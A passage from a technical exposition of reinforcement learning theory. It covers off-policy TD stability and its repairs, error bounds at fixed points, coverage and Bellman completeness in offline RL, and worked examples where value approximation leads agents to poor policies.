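Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, gave a different proof of this condition and used it to show that unmodified TD(0) converges off-policy for a class of problems with reversible Markov chains. A Markov chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from any state i to any state j as often as from j to i. Many models of queues and physical systems have this property. In the theorem, the agent samples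 states from one reversible chain and evaluates another with the same possible transitions. Each pair of neighbouring states has a ratio in each chain, which is the probability of moving from i to j divided by the probability of moving back. If this ratio differs between the two chains by at most a factor c for every pair, and γ is below 2/(c + 1), then w converges with probability 1.

Suppose the evaluated policy moves left or right along a row of states with equal probability, while the agent that collects the data moves right with probability p. Both chains are reversible, and c equals p/(1 − p) when p is at least one half. The theorem guarantees convergence for p below 0.55 if γ = 0.9, and below 0.505 if γ = 0.99. Earlier results showed only that a sufficiently small discount factor ensures convergence, so an explicit limit is an advance, but at the discount factors many agents use, it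 allows very little difference between the policies. Overmars and colleagues obtain better limits for simple random walks when more is known about the two processes.

They also note that the evaluated chain need not be reversible, as long as every transition can also happen in the opposite direction. The two-state chain fails even this weaker requirement, because state 2 never leads back to state 1.

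### What the repairs change

Most research on the problem changes the algorithm instead. The main repairs act on different parts of the triad:

| Repair | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| λ close to 1 | less bootstrapping | noisier targets |
| averaging approximators | the kind of function | many stored examples |
| full importance weighting | the effective sampling distribution | extreme variance |
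| emphatic TD | the effective sampling distribution | high variance |
| gradient TD | the update rule | extra parameters and a second step size |
| least-squares TD | the update rule | computation per step grows with the square of the number of parameters |

Reducing bootstrapping can make off-policy learning stable. *On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) cites a proof that the average update of off-policy TD(λ) is stable when λ is close enough to 1. On the two-state chain with half the updates at each state, λ must exceed about 0.95. The agent then relies mostly on rewards many steps ahead and loses much of the benefit of bootstrapping.

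Geoffrey Gordon proposed using only approximators that compute each estimate as an average of stored values. An average cannot be further from the truth than the worst value in it, so the shrinkage argument for tables still works. The feature 2 in the two-state chain breaks this rule because it doubles any error in w. Sutton and colleagues object that averaging seems to require storing many training examples, which removes the advantage of having few parameters. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) extends the averaging principle to Q-learning with infinitely many coefficients.

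**A different update rule.** Gradient TD methods keep all three ingredients of the triad. They choose an error measure and move the parameters downhill on it, which ordinary TD does not do, because it ignores the effect of the parameters on the target. The usual measure is the projected Bellman error, the part of the Bellman error that the features can represent. With C = ΦᵀDΦ, the average update becomes

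AᵀC⁻¹(b − Aw)

The matrix that multiplies w is now AᵀC⁻¹A instead of A. It is positive definite whenever A has an inverse, whatever the sampling distribution. In the one-parameter chain it is A²/C, which can't be negative because A is squared. The fixed point is unchanged because the update is still zero where Aw = b.

The new update contains a product of averages, and one sampled transition doesn't give an unbiased estimate of that product. The agent therefore learns a second list of parameters that estimates C⁻¹(b − Aw), which needs its own step size. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents two standard versions, GTD2 and TDC, which both converge off-policy. Squaring A can also make learning slow. With half the updates at state 1, an exact second estimate and α = 0.1, w halves in about 78 average updates. At d = 4%, where A is only −0.0008, halving takes about 42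 million. Research on faster versions continues. *Behavior-Induced Mirror-Prox Temporal-Difference Learning for Faster Off-Policy Prediction* (2026) proves that its method converges with probability 1, and proves that the parameters stay bounded rather than assuming it.

Baird proposed using gradient descent to minimize the Bellman error. This method often learns slowly, and it needs two independent samples of the next state from the same starting state, which an agent can seldom get outside a simulator.

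Importance weighting with a single ratio per update corrects the transition probabilities, P, but not the share of updates each state receives, D. Suppose that in either state of the chain the agent can go left, to state 1, or right, to state 2. The evaluated policy always goes right, but the agent chooses between them with equal probability, so it spends half its time in each state. Importance weighting multiplies each update by the action's probability under the evaluated policy divided by its probability under the agent's behaviour. This ratio is 2 for right and 0 for left. The weighted transitions match the evaluated policy, but half the updates still take place at state 1, so A is still −0.47.

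To correct D as well, the agent can multiply together the ratios from all its past actions. Precup, Sutton and Dasgupta proposed this in 2001. After 20 steps in the example, the product is 2²⁰, about a million, if the agent has gone right every time, and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1, as it should be. But in nearly every run the agent learns nothing from that step, and in one run in a million the update is a million times too large. Sutton and colleagues report that researchers eventually abandoned the method because of its variance.

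Many algorithms cap the ratios to control the variance, which brings back some of the original problem. *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* (2026) describes three neural-network agents trained with Retrace, which caps the ratios, to make a simulated dog walk. All three runs were unstable, and in two of them the values exploded early in training. The ratios had become so small that the targets used rewards from only a short way ahead and relied heavily on bootstrapping. A version with no correction learned steadily, though somewhat more slowly.

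### How emphatic TD reweights the states

Emphatic TD looks for a weighting that is easier to estimate than the policy's long-run distribution and still makes A positive definite. It multiplies each weighted update by a number F, the follow-on trace. In the simplest version, F starts at 1 and then changes at each step:

F ← 1 + γ × (the last action's importance ratio) × F

A state thus gains emphasis when the evaluated policy would have reached it from states that the agent visited earlier. Let d(s) be how often the agent visits state s, and let f(s) be the average emphasis on s, weighted by d(s). By construction, the discounted emphasis flowing into s from its predecessors equals f(s) minus d(s), so it is always less than f(s). With the earlier inequality, this shows that A is positive definite for any behaviour that tries every action the evaluated policy might take.

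In the example, f is 0.5 for state 1 and 99.5 for state 2. State 1 receives only 0.5% of the emphasis, well below the threshold of 3.9%, and

A = −0.98 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 99.5 = 3.49

With α = 0.1, the average update multiplies w by 0.65, which is a rapid contraction.

### A stable average with unstable samples

An actual run of emphatic TD on this chain behaves very differently. Whenever the agent goes left, the ratio of 0 wipes out the trace, so F is always 1 in state 1. Each move to the right then roughly doubles it, to 2.98, 6.90, 14.7 and so on. With α = 0.1, a single step multiplies w by one of three factors:

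- 1, if the agent goes left
- 1.196, if it goes right from state 1
- 1 − 0.008F, if it goes right from state 2

The last factor is 0.98 when F is 2.98, 0.03 when F reaches 121 after six moves to the right, and −2.8 when F reaches 476 after eight. Because the factors multiply, the average of the logarithms of their sizes determines how w grows in the long run. This average is positive, and the size of w grows by about 1.5% per step in the long run, so w diverges with probability 1 even though the average update contracts.

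Both facts can hold because the average update adds the factors while a run multiplies them. A factor of −2.8 counts as a strong pull towards zero in the average, but in a run it makes w overshoot zero and end up nearly three times as large, with the opposite sign. The average also depends on events that no run will contain. Half of the emphasis on state 2 comes from unbroken sequences of 71 or more moves to the right, and the agent is in such a sequence on about one step in 2 × 10²¹. On ordinary steps F is much smaller, and the corrections at state 2 are too weak to cancel the growth from state 1.

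A smaller step size helps only if it is very small. With α = 0.01, w still grows by about 0.13% per step. With α = 0.0001, w shrinks in a typical run, but the average size of w over many independent runs still grows without limit. Long sequences of moves to the right are rare, but as a sequence gets longer, the factor by which it multiplies w grows faster than its probability falls.

The same gap between averages and samples exists well beyond emphatic TD. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) states that a contracting average does not by itself keep the sampled parameters bounded. This gap need not cause trouble when there is a fixed limit on the size of individual updates. *Self-Normalized Inference for Constant-Stepsize Temporal-Difference Learning under Markovian Sampling* (2026) studies ordinary TD under such conditions.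 A single update may still move two copies of the learner further apart, but over a long enough block of updates the copies come together and the effect of their starting points fades. In the example, however, the follow-on trace has no upper limit, and its variance is infinite.

Huizhen Yu's 2015 proof that emphatic TD converges with probability 1 avoids the problem by using step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far. The overshooting eventually stops because α falls faster than large traces appear. But such step sizes can make learning extremely slow, as the examples with tables showed. Yu therefore analysed constant and more slowly shrinking step sizes in *Weak Convergence Properties of Constrained Emphatic Temporal-difference Learning* (2016), for versions of the algorithm that confine the parameters to a bounded region. Because this constraint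 itself prevents divergence, bounded parameters are no evidence that the underlying updates are stable.

Experiments show the same weakness. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the original emphatic TD converged on a two-state problem but diverged on Baird's counterexample, despite the theorem about its average update. Versions that cap the trace learned slowly on the counterexample, but their errors fell.

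The agent can also replace the trace with a learned estimate of its average in each state. In the two-state example, the average is 1 in state 1 and F₂ in state 2, where F₂ = 1 + 0.99 × (1 + F₂), which gives F₂ = 199. With these averages as fixed weights and α = 0.1, a move to the right from state 2 always multiplies w by −0.59, and w shrinks by about 8% per step in the long run. The agent can learn the averages by bootstrapping backwards in time, from its estimate for the previous state, so it needs only ordinary transitions and no long sequences of moves to the right. *Learning Expected Emphatic Traces for Deep RL* tested this idea on a milder variant of Baird's problem and found it more stable than the sampled trace. However, the proof that A is positive definite does not apply until the learned averages are accurate.

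## When the estimates converge, how far from the true values can they be?

A stable update rule can still converge to the wrong values, because the features usually cannot represent the true ones. The sampling distribution then affects which values the estimates converge to, as well as whether they converge.

### The projected fixed point

Start with estimates that the features can represent, and compute the exact target for every state. The resulting list of targets is usually one that the features cannot represent. Linear TD in effect replaces it with the closest list that they can, where "closest" means the smallest mean squared difference under the sampling distribution. This replacement is a projection, written Π. The learner is at its fixed point when computing the targets and projecting them returns the estimates it started with:

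Φw = Π(R + γPΦw)

Here R lists the expected reward in each state. When no feature is redundant, this equation has the same solutions as Aw = b.

According to Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, the fixed point is the true value function if the projected equation has only one solution and the features can represent the true values, a property called realizability. Without realizability, the fixed point cannot be the true value function, and in general it isn't even the closest function that the features can represent.

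### The on-policy bound

For on-policy data, there is a limit on how much worse the fixed point can be than the closest representable function. Let v be the true values, V the fixed point, and ‖u‖ the root mean square of u over states, weighted by the sampling distribution. The smallest achievable error is ‖Πv − v‖, where Πv is the representable function closest to v.

The error V − v is the sum of V − Πv, which the features can represent, and Πv − v, which is perpendicular to everything they can represent. By Pythagoras' theorem,

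‖V − v‖² = ‖V − Πv‖² + ‖Πv − v‖²

Both V and Πv are projections of one-step targets, and the rewards in those targets cancel, so V − Πv = γΠP(V − v). A projection never makes a list longer. With on-policy data, averaging over next states doesn't either, because the next states have the same distribution as the current ones. Hence ‖V − Πv‖ is at most γ‖V − v‖, and rearranging gives

‖V − v‖ ≤ ‖Πv − v‖ / √(1−γ²)

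For γ = 0.99 the factor is about 7. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1997 paper contains a cruder bound with the factor 1/(1−γ), which is 100. For γ = 0.999 the two factors are about 22 and 1,000.

Less bootstrapping tightens the guarantee. A table in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bounds the error of on-policy TD(λ) at (1−λγ)/(1−γ) times the best achievable error. At γ = 0.99, raising λ from 0 to 0.9 lowers this factor from 100 to about 11. At λ = 1 the factor is 1, so Monte Carlo learning reaches the best achievable error, though with noisier targets.

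The bound is a multiple of the best achievable error, so if the features are poor, seven times that error may be very large. The bound also weights each state's error by how often the state is visited. A state that receives one update in 10,000 can be wrong by 10 and add only 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the mean squared error. If that state is the top of a staircase, a low average error is almost no evidence that the robot values it correctly.

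### Off-policy fixed points

When the data are off-policy, averaging over next states can increase the size of an error, so the proof of the on-policy error bound fails. Kolter showed in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (2011) that no general bound can replace it, because the fixed point can be arbitrarily far from the true values even when the features can represent those values almost exactly.

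A constructed example shows how this happens. Take the two-state chain from the previous section and add a reward r for leaving state 1. The true values are now r and 0, and the estimates are still w and 2w. If a share d of the updates takes place at state 1, the average update is zero at

w = dr / (0.04 − 1.02d)

The denominator is A, which the reward leaves unchanged, so learning is still stable whenever d is below about 3.92%. Every row of this table therefore describes a stable learner:

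| Share of updates at state 1 | Fixed point w | Error, as a multiple of the best achievable |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.34r | 6.7 |
| 2% | 1.02r | 14 |
| 3% | 3.2r | 37 |
| 3.9% | 177r | 1,800 |

When 3.9% of the data come from state 1, the learner converges to estimates of about 177r and 355r, where the true values are r and 0. The reward contributes only 0.039r to the average update, but the fixed point is that contribution divided by A, which is 0.00022. Purely on-policy data come entirely from state 2, so w converges to 0. The estimate for state 1 is then wrong by r, but the weighted error is zero because state 1 has no weight.

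The features in this chain are poor. Even the best w at d = 3.9% gives state 1 a value of only 0.01r. Kolter's own example has good features. It has two states, and each is equally likely to come next, whatever the current state. The discount factor is 0.99, the true values are 1 and 1.05, and the single feature is 1 in the first state and 1.051 in the second, so w = 1 is wrong by at most 0.001. With equal updates at both states, which is on-policy here, the fixed point is w = 0.998. The fixed point rises to w = 1.31 when the first state receives 70% of the updates, and to about 10 at 71.1%. A passes through zero at a slightly higher share, and the error grows without limit as the share approaches that point.

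In these examples the dangerous range is narrow, and a small change in the sampling distribution removes most of the error. But both examples have only one parameter. With many parameters, A has many eigenvalues, and any of them may come close to zero.

Kolter also identified a set of off-policy distributions for which a bound still holds. The bound requires that averaging over next states and then projecting never increases the norm of any function the features can represent. The error is then at most (1 + γκ)/(1−γ) times the best achievable error, where κ measures how unevenly the sampling departs from the policy's long-run distribution. If one state receives half its on-policy share of updates, another receives twice its share, and all others lie in between, κ is 2 and the factor is about 300 at γ = 0.99.

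Emphatic TD reweights the updates, which bounds the error at its fixed point. *Generalized Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (2015) implies that, when errors are weighted by emphasis, the original version's error is at most 1/√(1−γ) times the best achievable, or 10 times at γ = 0.99. In the rewarded chain with half the visits in each state, its fixed point is w = 0.14r, with about four times the best achievable error. Both figures apply only to the fixed point, and a run may diverge from it, as the previous section showed.

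### When regularisation makes the error worse

Regularisation, a common precaution, adds a penalty on large parameters. With a penalty of strength η on the squared size of w, the fixed point solves (A + ηI)w = b. In ordinary regression, the matrix in place of A has no negative eigenvalues, so a stronger penalty always shrinks the solution. In off-policy learning, A can have negative eigenvalues, and a small penalty can then bring one of them closer to zero.

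The rewarded chain shows this at d = 10%, where A is −0.062. Ordinary TD diverges there, but least-squares TD solves the equation directly and gives w = −1.6r without a penalty. A penalty of 0.05 changes this to −8.3r, and a penalty of 0.06 changes it to −50r. At 0.062 there is no solution. The solution shrinks towards zero only when the penalty is well above that value.

Manek and Kolter, in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning* (2022), built a series of such counterexamples. Most use a chain of three states with two features that can represent the true values to within about 0.0001. For one sampling distribution, the regularised solution is never better than guessing zero in every state, whatever the penalty strength η. For another, the error grows without limit as η approaches 0.0634. Engineers often avoid such points by setting a minimum penalty that makes every eigenvalue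 positive. In one example, the unregularised solution is better than guessing zero, but every penalty above that minimum makes it worse than guessing zero. Manek and Kolter also give three sampling distributions for which no single penalty works well, which matters when the data change during training.

Here, "diverge" refers to the error of the fixed point, which grows without limit near η = 0.0634. This happens under a distribution for which unregularised TD would be unstable. If the average TD update is already stable, adding η to every eigenvalue cannot make it unstable.

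Regularisation can do harm in another way when a learner estimates its own sampling correction. Manek and Kolter studied COF-PAC, a method that learns the emphasis weights and the values together. In their example, COF-PAC finds the right values without a penalty, but a penalty of about 0.0002 on the emphasis model changes the effective sampling distribution enough to make the value model's error arbitrarily large. Adding a separate penalty on the value model doesn't restore good estimates.

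Manek and Kolter found similar behaviour in small neural networks when they trained 100 networks, each with three hidden neurons, on a nine-state chain. Under some sampling distributions the networks did worse than guessing zero, with or without regularisation. Under one distribution the error rose near η = 0.001 before falling again. These cases were deliberately chosen, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. Manek and Kolter still consider regularisation reasonable and recommend testing penalties across several orders of magnitude.

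### How coverage enters the bounds

The discussion so far has assumed unlimited data. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions, so its estimates also have sampling error. The agent can't collect more data where its estimates are poor, so its guarantees depend on the data's coverage of states and actions.

The concentrability coefficient, C, is the usual measure of the mismatch between the data and the evaluated policy's visits. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy would visit a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. Later visits count for less, according to the discount factor γ. C is 1 when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if the policy would visit a pair that the data lack.

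C can be far smaller than the products of importance ratios in the previous section. For example, a task might have one state and two actions, with data from random choices and an evaluated policy that always takes the same action. The product can then double with every step, but C is 2 however long the task lasts. The data need to cover the states and actions that the policy visits, but not its whole sequences of actions.

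Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári used such coefficients in a 2008 analysis of fitted value iteration. This method computes a target for each sampled state from the current estimates, fits a new function to the targets by regression, and repeats. Their bound limits how much return the final greedy policy loses compared with the best policy. In its mean-square form, the leading term is

(2γ/(1−γ)²) × √C × (inherent Bellman error)

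The bound also includes a term for sampling noise and one that shrinks in proportion to γᵏ after k rounds. C here covers the sequences of policies needed for the analysis. The inherent Bellman error measures how far the targets computed from a function in the class can be from the nearest function in the class. This error can be large even when the class contains the true values. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 19,800, so the bound can permit a large loss even when the misfit in each regression is small.

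Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, derive a related bound for predicting the return of one policy. The derivation has four steps:

1. The error in the predicted return equals 1/(1−γ) times the average Bellman error over the state-action pairs that the policy visits.
2. This average is no larger in size than the root mean square of the Bellman error over the same pairs.
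3. Replacing the policy's distribution with that of the data multiplies the root mean square by at most √C.
4. If the function class is suitable, the regression keeps the root mean square on the data small, in proportion to 1/√n for n transitions.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most a constant times

(1/(1−γ)²) × √(C × L / n)

where L is the logarithm of the number of functions in the class divided by the permitted probability of failure. For γ = 0.99, C = 10 and L = 10, an error of at most 1 requires about ten billion transitions, ignoring the constant. Like the earlier sample counts, this is a worst-case guarantee.

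An accurate prediction of the average return doesn't imply an accurate value in each state, because positive and negative Bellman errors can cancel. Jiang and Xie show that for linear functions, data covering a single direction in feature space, the policy's average feature vector, can be enough to predict the average return accurately, even if some of the states the policy visits are missing from the data. To guarantee that the value function is accurate across states, the data must cover more.

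Choosing a policy is also more demanding than evaluating one. A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated return needs coverage of every policy it might pick, since an error on any of them could make a bad policy look best. Pessimistic methods pick the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, and need good coverage of only one good policy to perform about as well as that policy. For tables, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that a finite coverage coefficient for the optimal policy is necessary and sufficient. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better policy than the one that collected the data.

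### Why representing the true values is not enough

The fourth step in the derivation implicitly relies on a strong condition. Each round of regression fits targets computed from the previous estimates, and these targets may lie outside the class even when the true values lie inside it. The usual requirement is Bellman completeness, which means that the exact targets computed from any function in the class also form a function in the class.

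The unrewarded two-state chain fails this test. If the current estimates are w and 2w, the exact targets are 1.98w in both states, but the class can only represent pairs in which the second value is twice the first. With equal weight on the two states, the best fit has parameter 1.188w. Each round therefore increases w by about 19%, even though the data are unlimited, the regression is exact and the class contains the true values.

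Enlarging the function class can destroy completeness. On this chain, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, because its targets are also zero. Adding the function with values 1 and 2 makes the class incomplete, because that function's targets are both 1.98. In ordinary regression, an engineer who suspects that a model is too simple can try a richer one and needs only more data, but here the richer model can violate completeness more badly than the simpler one did.

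Fitted methods can fail without completeness. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) shows that, for one notion of coverage, no algorithm can always succeed efficiently with realizability and good coverage alone. The paper assumes that the action values of every policy are exactly linear in m known features, and that the data at each step cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. Even so, for some tasks of H steps, any algorithm needs on the order of (m/2)ᴴ samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant.

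The construction divides the task into H layers. Each layer has m/2 ordinary states with two actions each, and each of the m state-action pairs has its own feature. The data contain all these pairs equally often. Each layer also has one extra state that never appears in the data. Its feature vector is the sum of the feature vectors of m/2 ordinary pairs, divided by √(m/2) to give it length 1. If those pairs all have the value u, the extra state has the value √(m/2) × u by linearity. One action in every ordinary state leads to the extra state of the next layer, so the values grow by a factor of √(m/2) with each layer back from the end.

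For m = 20 and H = 20, a task with a few hundred states, this growth is a factor of about 10¹⁰. A difference of 10⁻¹⁰ in the average final reward therefore changes the value at the start by about 1, and detecting that difference in noisy rewards takes about 10²⁰ samples. The features determine the value of the extra state exactly, but they also amplify every error in the values the learner must infer it from. In a one-step task, the same assumptions are enough for ordinary regression to succeed.

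This failure might be due to poor coverage, since the data never include the extra states and the concentrability coefficient is therefore infinite. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) showed that learning can fail even with good coverage, confirming a conjecture that Chen and Jiang made in 2019. In its theorem there are two actions, the class contains only two functions, and the true action-value function of every policy is one of those two. The data cover everything that any policy could reach, with a coefficient of at most 16. Yet any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. Since the number of states can be arbitrarily large, no guarantee can depend only on the coverage, the horizon and the size of the class.

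The construction relies on over-coverage, meaning that the data include states no policy can reach. A simplified hypothetical example shows why extra data can hurt. From a start state, the agent can stop for a reward of 0.5 or continue to a middle layer of N states. Only half of these states are reachable, and the agent lands on one of them at random. The learner is not told which half is reachable. In one version of the task, the reachable states give a reward of 1 and the others give 0. In the other version, these rewards are swapped. The data consist of separate transitions, half from the start state and half from middle states chosen at random.

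In both versions, half of the recorded middle states give a reward of 1. The learner can tell the versions apart only if some state appears both as a destination from the start and as a state with a recorded reward. With a trillion middle states, it takes about two million transitions on average to see one such match. Without the unreachable states in the data, a single recorded reward would be enough to tell the versions apart. Foster and colleagues' construction is more elaborate because it must also keep the values of every policy within the two candidate functions.

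The difficulty remains even when the data come from real policies. A second theorem by Foster and colleagues covers data from a mixture of policies, which cannot contain unreachable states. A state may still be common at one step of the task and rare at another, which creates similar false correlations. The number of samples must then grow with a power of the number of states, or exponentially in either the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon.

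These theorems also describe worst cases, but they show that a sufficiently expressive network and a broad data set do not guarantee accurate values.

### Conditions that restore the guarantees

Guarantees become possible again under stronger assumptions about the task, the function class or the data. With Bellman completeness and bounded concentrability, the number of samples needed no longer depends on the number of states. Completeness holds for a linear class if the expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features, but this is a strong assumption about the environment that an engineer can seldom check. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, notes that for linear functions, neither completeness nor the ability to represent every policy's values implies the other.

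Realizability alone is enough for least-squares TD if A is far enough from having a zero eigenvalue. Jiang and Xie bound the error in the parameters by the sampling error in A and b divided by the smallest singular value of A. For on-policy data, 1−γ controls this singular value. In other cases it is hard to interpret, and rescaling the features can change it. In the rewarded chain at d = 3.9%, it is 0.00022, so dividing by it would magnify sampling errors about 4,500-fold.

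Stronger data coverage can also replace completeness. The BVFT method compares two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. It groups state-action pairs that have nearly equal values under each candidate, and treats each group as one entry in a table. Because updates on such a table cannot increase the largest error, the learner can test each candidate against its own targets. If values range up to 100 and the groups have a width of 1, there are at most about 10,000 groups, however many states the task has. The data must cover the policy's visits in the simplified task that each grouping creates, which is harder to verify than ordinary concentrability.

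Another approach learns both the values and the ratio of how often the policy visits each pair to how often the pair appears in the data. Jiang and Xie show that a method of this kind needs no completeness if one function class contains the true values and another contains the true ratios, but the engineer then has to choose two suitable classes. Recent work applies related ideas to fitted methods. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) weights the regressions by occupancy, meaning how often the evaluated policy visits each pair. This addresses the mismatch that breaks the on-policy proof, but the learner needs good weights. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) covers how to estimate the ratios.

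*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) studies offline learning of the optimal action values. It claims the first characterisation of when this is possible without completeness in tasks of low Bellman rank, where a small number of dimensions captures how the Bellman errors of candidate functions vary with the policy that collects the data. It also describes the role of completeness beyond linear functions as still poorly understood.

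## Can a learner that converges settle on a bad policy?

A greedy agent's value estimates affect its behaviour only through how they rank actions. The estimates can therefore converge, and even be accurate on average, while the agent's policy collects very little reward.

### How much return a value error can cost

A classical bound limits the damage. Suppose the agent knows the environment's probabilities and chooses each action by looking one step ahead, using estimates V that are within ε of the optimal values in every state. From any starting state, the return of this greedy policy is then below the best possible return by at most

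2γε/(1−γ)

Errors of up to ε in V can make the agent's chosen action look up to γε better than it is and the best action look up to γε worse, so each choice loses at most 2γε in value. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most 2γε/(1−γ). If the agent instead chooses from a table of action values with largest error ε, each choice can lose up to 2ε, and the bound becomes 2ε/(1−γ).

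The bound is 18ε for γ = 0.9 and 198ε for γ = 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100. An error of 1 in every state is only 1% of that range, but the bound allows a loss of 198, more than any policy could lose. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 only if the errors are no larger than about 0.005.

No better bound holds for all tasks. Suppose an agent can stay in its current state, with a reward of −1.98 per step, or move permanently to a state where every reward is 0, with no reward for the move itself. The optimal value of both states is 0. If the agent's estimates are 1 for the current state and −1 for the other, staying looks worth −1.98 + 0.99 = −0.99, and leaving also looks worth −0.99. An agent that breaks the tie by staying loses 1.98 at every step, for a discounted total of 198.

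Small mistakes also add up for the corridor robot that ranks left first in cell 2. Moving left once reduces its return by only 0.171 if it acts perfectly afterwards, but it repeats the mistake every two steps. Its total loss is 0.171/(1 − 0.81) = 0.9, which is the entire value of the cell.

The bound requires a limit on the largest error in any state, but the on-policy guarantee in the previous section limits only a weighted average of the errors. The two results therefore cannot be combined into a guarantee about the policy.

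### A smaller error and a worse policy

Suppose two states have true values of 10 and 5, and the agent heads for the one with the higher estimate. Estimates of 15 and 0 are each wrong by 5 but rank the states correctly, while estimates of 7 and 8 are each wrong by only 3 but reverse the order. *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999) gives this example and also shows that TD learning can start with the right ranking and converge to the wrong one.

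Their system has two states, A and B, and the same two actions are available in each. One action leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B otherwise, and the other leads to B with probability 0.8 and to A otherwise. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it stays in B for another step, and γ is 0.5. The best policy always takes the action that usually leads to B, which makes A worth 0.64 and B worth 1.44. The only feature is 2 in A and 1 in B, so the estimated values are 2w and w, and B's estimate is higher only if w is negative.

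Weaver and Baxter started from w = −10, which gives value estimates of −20 for state A and −10 for state B. These can't be right in a task with no negative rewards, but their greedy policy is optimal. Training on data from the optimal policy then moved w to 0.88, which gives the smallest mean squared error the feature allows. The error fell from 20.64 to 1.12 for A and from 11.44 to 0.56 for B. But the new greedy policy heads for A and earns a reward on 4% of steps instead of 64%. This happened even though every condition of the on-policy convergence theorem held.

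Weaver and Baxter found a similar effect in backgammon. They froze a partly trained network, used it to play games, and trained a copy on those games. To measure the copy's error, they estimated the true values of 2,000 positions by playing each one out 200 times. The copy's share of wins against a standard opponent fell from 46% to 30%. Its error rose at first and then fell by half, while its play kept getting worse. In ordinary self-play, about half of the networks went through a similar dip but recovered and ended up about as strong as the others.

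### Five states and three outcomes

The data in these experiments came from a fixed policy. When an agent acts on its own value estimates, a change in how it ranks actions also changes the data it collects. Young and Sutton (2020) built three small tasks to show what can happen as a result, in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*.

Each task has five states, A to E, and the agent makes a single choice, in state A. Going left takes it through B and D for a total reward of 0, and going right takes it through C and E for a total reward of 2, with no discounting. The value function has three parameters, one for A, one shared by B and E, and one shared by C and D. Each path visits only one state from each pair, so the function can represent either policy's values exactly in the states that policy visits.

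The agent alternates between fitting the value function to the true returns of its current policy and switching to the policy that is greedy for the fitted values. Suppose C is worth 2, E is worth 3, B is worth 0 and D is worth −1, and the agent starts with the best policy, going right. It visits C and E and fits both values exactly. But B shares its parameter with E, so the estimate for B is now 3. This is higher than the estimate of 2 for C, so the agent switches to going left. On the left path it fits the values of B and D exactly, which changes the estimate for C to −1. Left still looks better, because the estimate for B is 0, so the agent goes left forever.

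The other two tasks differ only in where the rewards lie along the two paths:

| Outcome | True values of B, C, D, E | Estimates of B and C after going left | Estimates of B and C after going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0 and 1, so switch to right | 3 and 2, so switch to left |
| Two fixed points | 0, 2, −1, −1 | 0 and −1, so keep left | −1 and 2, so keep right |
| Worst policy | 0, 2, −1, 3 | 0 and −1, so keep left | 3 and 2, so switch to left |

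In the task with two fixed points, an agent whose starting policy is to go right more than a quarter of the time ends with the best policy, and otherwise it ends with the worst.

### Acting on the values of unvisited states

All three outcomes have the same cause. The agent fits its values to the states its current policy visits, but to improve the policy it must compare those values with the values of states the policy seldom or never visits. The data does little or nothing to correct the latter, so they depend on which states happen to share parameters.

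The agent in these tasks fits its values to complete returns, so bootstrapping is not the cause. Young and Sutton proved that a bootstrapped method, approximate value iteration, has the same fixed points in all three tasks. Monte Carlo targets therefore don't help here, although they removed the instability in the two-state chain.

Exploration may not help either. In the worst-policy task, if the agent goes right with probability p, the best-fitting estimates are 3p for B and 3p − 1 for C. The estimate for B is always higher by exactly 1, however often the agent tries each path. A different weighting of the states would help. If the agent goes each way half the time, the estimate for C rises above the estimate for B once B and C have more than twice the weight of D and E. The result depends on the sampling distribution, as stability does, but here the estimates converge under either weighting.

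Young and Sutton ran three standard algorithms 30 times on each task. One was Q-learning with a random action on 5% of steps. The other two were actor-critic methods, which train a separate policy using a learned value function, the critic. One critic used Monte Carlo targets and the other used TD(0).

On the worst-policy task, all three algorithms consistently converged to the inferior policy. Q-learning moved towards the better policy at first, then suddenly moved away from it as its values became more accurate. On the task with two fixed points, every algorithm reached each fixed point in some runs, though some runs with the TD(0) critic seemed to reach neither. On the oscillation task, Q-learning kept switching between left and right, while the actor-critic methods settled on random mixtures of the two for which the two estimates were about equal.

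Young and Sutton then trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on similar tasks in which no two states had the same input. With four hidden units, the network learned a good policy on every task, though very slowly on the worst-policy task. With two hidden units, it had too little capacity to represent every state's value separately. On the worst-policy task, 23 of the 30 small networks ended with values that favoured the inferior policy, and the other seven oscillated. On the task with two fixed points, every run eventually found the better policy, though many first approached the worse one.

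A larger network is thus a remedy when it can represent all the relevant values. Young and Sutton argue that this will not always be possible, because agents will face worlds much larger than their capacity. They add that even a large network may show similar effects, because training never fits its values perfectly.

### Greedy regions and sliding modes

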